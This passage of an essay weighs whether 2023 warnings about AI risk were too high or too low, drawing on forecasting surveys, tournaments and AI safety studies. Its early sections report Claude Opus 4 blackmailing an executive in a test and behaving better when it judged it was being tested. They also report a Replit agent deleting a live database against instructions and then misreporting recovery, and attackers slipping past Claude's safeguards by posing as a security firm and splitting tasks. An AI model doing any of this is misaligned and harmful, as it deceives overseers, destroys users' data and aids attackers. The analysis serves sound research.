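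Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, reported a third example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Apollo is concerned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them. So far, this is evidence that the model can reason this way and occasionally does, but not that any harm has resulted.

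Other studies suggest that developers can train much of this away. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a short set of rules against secretly breaking instructions. Across 26 tests, covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

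Kutasov and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on it, but separate audits found no improvement. So a good test score can mean that a model behaves better, or only that it was trained on similar cases.

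The main difficulty in interpreting all these results is that models may detect when they are being tested. In the email experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues also found that their models mentioned being tested more often after training, and that recognizing tests explained part of the improvement. The fall from 13% to 0.4% therefore overstates by an unknown amount how much safer the model became.

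Suppose someone gave equal odds in 2023 to Russell's view and LeCun's. If she thinks results like these had an 80% chance if Russell was right and a 30% chance if LeCun was, she should now give Russell's view 73%, up from 50%. But her second factor is the chance that *very* capable AI acts dangerously, and the training results point the other way. After weighing this evidence, she could reasonably set that factor above or below the 20% in the example.

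### Misuse, accidents and safeguards

The second factor also includes people who use AI to do harm. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got past its safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm and splitting the attack into innocent-looking steps.

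This incident provides evidence on all three factors. Claude was capable enough to do most of a skilled job, people used it to do harm, and its own refusals failed. Another safeguard then worked when Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets. Claude also slowed the attackers down by making mistakes that a more capable model wouldn't make, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

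Accidents so far have been smaller than the catastrophes people feared. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted an investor's live database after he had told it to change nothing, then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Far more people were using AI by then, and journalists were looking harder for such stories, so the rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous per use. Most of these incidents are also poor evidence about extinction risk, because harms such as faked videos, even in large numbers, don't amount to a loss of human control.

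In the 2022 tournament, people who expected low risk argued that nobody would give AI control of critical systems, because the danger would be obvious. Others answered that people would do it anyway because it would be so much more efficient. The second group has turned out to be right about software, where companies now let agents change live code and run experiments. It is less clear which group is right about power grids or weapons, where mistakes do more harm and regulators are stricter.

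#### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the best case that rapid AI progress need not bring danger quickly. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and that they change much more slowly. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work, a gap that fits METR's results. They don't recommend relaxing about AI's risks, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against them.

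If they are right, the first factor matters less than it appears. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis still can't run a hospital until doctors, insurers and regulators let it, and each of them has time to notice problems.

However, slow institutions protect people only from harms that have to pass through those institutions. The espionage group didn't need a procurement department's approval to use Claude, and an AI that escaped its developers' control wouldn't need anyone's permission to act. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to fix vulnerable software, write rules and prepare for emergencies, which can weaken the third factor. The argument therefore works best against fears of a sudden transformation of the whole economy, and less well against fears of misuse or loss of control inside an AI company.

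### The 2023 warnings that had dates

Most of the prominent statements of 2023 can't have been proved wrong yet. The extinction statement gave no date, and Bengio's range for human-level AI, 5 to 20 years, doesn't begin until 2028. Since the pause letter, labs have trained many models much stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, but the letter didn't predict one by any particular date.

Some warnings were more specific, and one of them failed as a forecast for 2024. In June 2023, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt told CNBC that AI-generated falsehoods would make a mess of the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). In about half, nobody was trying to deceive voters, and most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta, which has an interest in reporting a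 low figure, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year.

Schmidt's prediction failed even though he was right that the tools would be good enough to make convincing fakes easily. He overestimated the harm, because false stories were already plentiful and voters were already wary of them. Of the three factors, the first was high and the others were lower than he thought.

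Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more serious warning to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply the missing knowledge for large biological attacks, allowing many more people to carry them out. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make biological weapons. The company's own test results were therefore close to the capability he had predicted, within the time he gave. No large AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, which could mean that the danger was smaller than Amodei thought, that the protections have worked, or that nobody capable has tried.

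The elections forecast counts against people's reliability in predicting harm from a new capability. It isn't direct evidence about extinction, because a society can withstand fake videos and still be vulnerable to an engineered disease.

### Putting the factors back together

The person who began at 3% can now revise her estimate. Suppose the mathematics results and the longer software tasks raise her first factor from 0.5 to 0.9. What happens to her total depends on the other two:

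| | Capability | Behaviour | Safeguards | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her estimate in 2023 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Capability revised | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour halved as well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.7% |
| Safeguards weaker as well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5% |

In the third row, she has also concluded from the training studies that dangerous behaviour is half as likely as she had thought. Her total is then slightly lower than in 2023, even though she had badly underestimated what AI could do. So someone who underestimated AI's capability didn't necessarily underestimate its risk. The factors can also influence one another, as in the fourth row. If very capable AI comes sooner, people have less time to prepare, and the safeguards may be more likely to fail.

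The effect of a capability surprise on someone's risk estimate also depends on how likely they already thought very capable AI was. If they gave it a 50% chance, the surprise can at most double their risk estimate, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If they gave it 13%, as the tournament's superforecasters did, the surprise can raise their estimate by a much larger factor.

Those superforecasters said roughly how far they would go. After the tournament, Hadshar reports, 78 of them answered some further questions, and so did 20-odd AI experts. The superforecasters in this group had put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. Assuming AGI by 2070, their median rose to 1%, and for extinction by 2200 it was 3%. The experts went from 2% to 6%, and to 7% for 2200. (These later questions asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause, so the figures may include other dangers.)

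So even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2070, the two groups' estimates for this century would still differ sixfold. That part of the disagreement concerns the second and third factors, and no theorem or software benchmark can settle it. But with the longer deadline, even the more sceptical group's estimate reached a few percent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found the same pattern with a finer breakdown. He had split the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and multiplied them to get 5%. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he compares this with the answers of a group of superforecasters, who gave 1% overall. Most of the gap comes from the last three steps:

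| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI seeks power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the three | 25% | 0.5% |

The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together those answers imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, more than twice the chance they gave for one by 2070. The later deadline explains some of the difference. The method may also explain some of it, because people who estimate a long chain of steps often set each probability a little too low, and the errors multiply. The three-factor estimate has the same weakness, but fewer steps where errors can enter.

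## Deciding what would show overshoot, undershoot or accuracy

Humanity's survival since 2023 is very weak evidence about whether the worried or the sceptics were right. If the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 10% in mid-2023, spread evenly over the period, humanity had about a 99.5% chance of surviving to the end of 2026. If the extinction risk was 0.1%, the chance of surviving that long was about 99.995%.

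Waiting longer hardly helps, because someone who gives those two figures even odds now should still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of having been right if humanity reaches 2100 unharmed. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A contest that paid out on the final result would always reward the lowest forecast, because prizes can be collected only if humanity survives.

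Judging the concern therefore takes evidence that arrives sooner. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain that the most important questions may take decades to settle, and that those settled quickly may have little to do with the long-run risk. They recommend using both kinds of question, and several research groups have since tried.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

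People can say now what they would believe about the risk if AI developed in a certain way. The Forecasting Research Institute collects such forecasts from a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts who answer questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too.

In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They did this for two scenarios, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these figures:

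| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasts like these can help distinguish a response to evidence from a response to other people. Suppose a panelist accepts both figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If progress turns out to be rapid and she raises her estimate to 10%, she is following a forecast she made before anyone around her was alarmed. If progress is slow and she raises it to 10% anyway, she should be able to point to other new evidence. The 2023 shift would be much easier to judge if researchers had recorded such forecasts before GPT-4 came out.

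The panel's estimates also give some support to the extinction statement's claim that AI risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of a global catastrophe to AI. Even under slow progress, the share was roughly 30%.

The difference between 2% and 10% doesn't measure how much danger fast progress itself creates. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that mask mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if a government imposes one, because governments are more likely to do so when many people are dying. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also have racing companies and weak regulators, and the 10% would include the danger they add.

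The panel also estimated the risk of catastrophe, not extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert thought AI was a quarter as likely to cause extinction as to cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. If the same ratio held here, the panel's 2% and 10% would imply extinction risks of about 0.5% and 2.5%. However, an AI that took permanent control without killing many people would count as an extinction-level outcome but not as a catastrophe in the panel's sense, so the total risk of extinction-level outcomes could be higher.

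In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Part of the gap between these figures and the panel's 2% and 10% comes from the question, which counted disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Much of the rest probably arises because the organisers invited people who work on these risks, and few people choose that work if they think the risks are tiny. If the actual risk is 4%, this group's median was about six times too high, while the panel's experts were roughly right.

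Even a well-designed panel can produce a misleading number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would say so would answer 23%, but so would someone who saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out.

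### Smaller disasters that can happen first

People would survive to record an AI disaster that fell far short of extinction. The June survey also asked about one such disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If it happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as possible causes.

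Superforecasters have generally put the probability of extinction from AI well below the experts' figure, yet they gave the higher number for this event. Seeing it happen therefore can't do much to settle their disagreement. Suppose the event would precede 90% of extinction-level outcomes and would also happen in 60% of futures without one. Seeing it would multiply a person's odds of such an outcome by only 90/60, or 1.5, raising a 3% probability to 4.4%. A disaster might also lower the remaining risk. Some panelists expected warning events to push governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

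One group of experts expects such disasters very soon, so its forecasts offer a sharper test. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap a lot, so the implied chance is lower, but it can't be below 21.5%.

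The June panel's answers imply about a 16% chance by 2031 (a quarter of 62%) of a disaster with the same financial threshold and a far lower death toll. By then, one group's forecasts may look noticeably worse than the other's. But the definitions could still make the comparison unreliable. A gradual loss of jobs might cost $100 billion without any single event. The study of 24 risks also allowed an outcome to count as catastrophic if it had "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", as quoted in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), and reasonable people could disagree about whether such impacts had occurred during the five years.

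Some measures of whether the concern was justified don't require a disaster. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. The median expert on the June panel expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Such figures are published every year and are easy to check, but they are much better evidence about fraud than about extinction risk.

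### Rewards for predicting other forecasters

Forecasters have little incentive to work hard on a question that won't be resolved until 2100. Reciprocal scoring addresses this by dividing good forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to do the same and report an honest estimate. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-range questions.

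Karger and colleagues tested it in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast outcomes such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told the first that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the real outcomes, the second that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that a lottery would decide. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which scored the whole range of each forecast, the group predicting superforecasters did slightly worse than the group predicting reality.

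People know from experience that superforecasters are good at short-range questions, such as those about the next four weeks, so predicting their answers is a sensible way to get at the truth. The same reasoning doesn't extend to human extinction by 2100, because nobody has a record of forecasting it well.

A more basic problem is that reciprocal scoring rewards people for agreeing with others, which produced substantial cascades in the urn experiments. The method guards against copying by keeping the groups apart, but a forecaster can still guess what the others are likely to think. If she knows something that they probably don't, she has a reason to leave it out of her answer, so her private information is lost much as it would be in a cascade. Large groups reduce this danger. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all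 miss it is about 0.5%.

A large group doesn't correct a mistaken assumption that everybody in it shares. Karger and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that agreement between teams may "reflect shared misconceptions". Reciprocal scoring is therefore better at reducing carelessness than at showing which group is right about AI.

### What would have changed minds in 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an eight-week project in which 22 people tried to find out why they disagreed about AI. It ran in April and May 2023, while the open letters were making headlines. Eleven participants were worried, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic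 put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the human population tiny or very poor for a million years. The median estimate among worried participants fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

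Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they moved so little. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They differed more over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

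Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking the problem more seriously than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because of the shift in public opinion, and mentioned "a public statement by most of the leading figures". These three became less worried because other people had become concerned, whereas the spreading alarm should have made them more worried if fear of AI were simply contagious.

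#### The questions that divided them

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions with an answer by 2030 that would change what they believed about 2100. For each one, they estimated how likely it was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the corresponding estimate if it didn't. The table gives some of the medians:

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
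|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
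| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and needn't fit together exactly.)

Answering the question about copying and shutdown would narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5%. One worried participant's estimate would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% if testers found those abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with her would stay at about 0.2% either way. So the two would disagree more if testers found the abilities and less if they didn't.

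For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising new evidence. Treating peers' changes of mind as evidence is reasonable for any one person, but it is also how cascades form, so a test of the 2023 concern shouldn't use later changes in opinion as evidence.

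The mathematics row is striking given what happened in 2026. The worried participants thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was less likely than the sceptics did, and neither group expected one to make much difference to the risk. By their own forecasts, such a proof is poor evidence about whether the alarm of 2023 was too high or too low.

These numbers are fragile. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the questions and about an hour on a few. One question was whether AI would cause two incidents with rising death tolls. In the ten-minute version, assuming that it would raised the median worried participant's risk estimate to 37%. In the hour-long version, the same assumption lowered the estimate to 17%. People could reasonably answer either way, since such incidents would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. But a crux is of little use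 if nobody knows whether it should raise or lower the estimate.

#### Better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better cruxes by interviewing 24 people, most of them experts, and turning their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters then rated how much they expected the answer to each question to change their view of extinction risk. On average, the questions due to resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

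The highest-rated question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. Another was whether, by 2030, AI systems would take away basic freedoms from many people in some country, for instance by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A later assessor can check specific thresholds like these. But for these eight forecasters, even the best question offered only about 6% as much information as learning whether AI will cause extinction.

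The numbers are small partly because of arithmetic. A person's current credence has to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone whose credence is 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because otherwise her average would already be above 0.1%. Sceptics who can't name a likely event that would change their minds may just be consistent, though they should be able to name an unlikely one.

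### Observations to fix in advance

A fair test needs a list of observations, with an agreed weight for each, before anybody knows the results. The weight is again a likelihood ratio, comparing how likely the observation is in futures that end in an extinction-level outcome with how likely it is in those that don't.

The table below applies such ratios to three readers. One starts at 0.1%, near the sceptics in the 2023 project. Another starts at 3%, a little below the median AI researcher, and the last starts at 20%, where the worried group ended up. The ratios are illustrative, and people who wanted to use the table would have to agree on their own ratios.

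| Observation by the end of 2030 | Ratio | From 0.1% | From 3% | From 20% | Verdict it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes two deadly incidents, the second much worse, and governments fail to respond effectively | 10 | 1% | 24% | 71% | Sceptics undershot, and probably the median researcher too |
| Independent testers find that a model can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory | 5 | 0.5% | 13% | 56% | Sceptics undershot |
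| One AI accident kills at least 50 people, and the authorities contain it | 1.5 | 0.15% | 4.4% | 27% | Very little about any group |
| AI solves more famous mathematical problems | 1 | 0.1% | 3% | 20% | None about any group |
| Testers search thoroughly for those same abilities in much stronger models and don't find them | 0.5 | 0.05% | 1.5% | 11% | The most worried overshot |
| Safety training keeps working in much stronger models, in tests they can't recognise as tests | 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 5% | The most worried overshot, and perhaps the median researcher too |

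The ratios for the second and fifth rows depend on each other because those rows are the two possible results of one search. Ratios of 5 and 0.5 are consistent if testers would find those abilities in 56% of the futures that end badly and in 11% of the others. The reader at 3% should then expect a 12% chance of rising to 13% and an 88% chance of falling to 1.5%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 3%, so she can't count on the search to prove her right. If nobody does a thorough search, neither row applies.

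The readers could also disagree about the ratios. The worried participant at 22.9% thought the copying and shutdown test was much weaker evidence than the ratios in the table suggest. Her answers imply a ratio of about 1.5 for a positive result, because she expected those abilities to be fairly common even in futures that turn out well. If two readers wrote down their ratios, they could at least see whether they disagree about the test or only about their starting probabilities.

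The belief at issue is that the risk is at least a few percent. To reach 3%, the reader at 0.1% would need evidence with a combined ratio of about 31. The first two observations would be enough, since 10 × 5 = 50, but only if each was separate evidence. If one dangerous model was responsible for both, the combined ratio would be much lower. The reader at 20% would fall below 3% after evidence of about 8 to 1 against. The last two observations would be enough, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 to 1 against.

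It's harder to show that a group tracked the risk. If testers found the dangerous abilities and the safety training also kept working, the two ratios would cancel out, so all three readers would stay where they started and each might feel vindicated. A strong case that the median researcher was about right would need enough evidence to bring people with very different starting points close to 5%, and no single observation in the table can do that.

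### How the verdict could still go wrong

Because of hindsight bias, people tend to remember having expected a disaster after it happens, or having been calm after a quiet decade. The usual protection is to record numerical estimates with their dates. The 22 participants of 2023 have an advantage over most commentators because they wrote down what they would believe in 2030 under several conditions. Old and new estimates should also answer the same question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question with its panel for the first time, one from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

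Either side can easily make the mistake of moving its threshold. A sceptic might say in 2026 that he would worry if a model evaded shutdown, then dismiss such a result in 2029 because the test was artificial. A worried researcher might say that human-level AI will bring disaster, then decide, once it has arrived safely, that the real danger starts later. Both could have good reasons, but they should count the observation as they had agreed to and present the new reason as a separate argument.

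Keeping to a threshold gives later readers more reason to trust the results, though it can seem pedantic. The June panel had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this, because the models had already been released.

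A threshold can also be too easy to meet. One of the sceptics pointed out that a model might copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown, "but only barely". People who agree on a ratio of 5 for that finding should therefore specify how capable the model has to be and whether it must act without instructions.

Finally, because of the prevention problem, the record should include any dangerous fault that testers found and developers then fixed.
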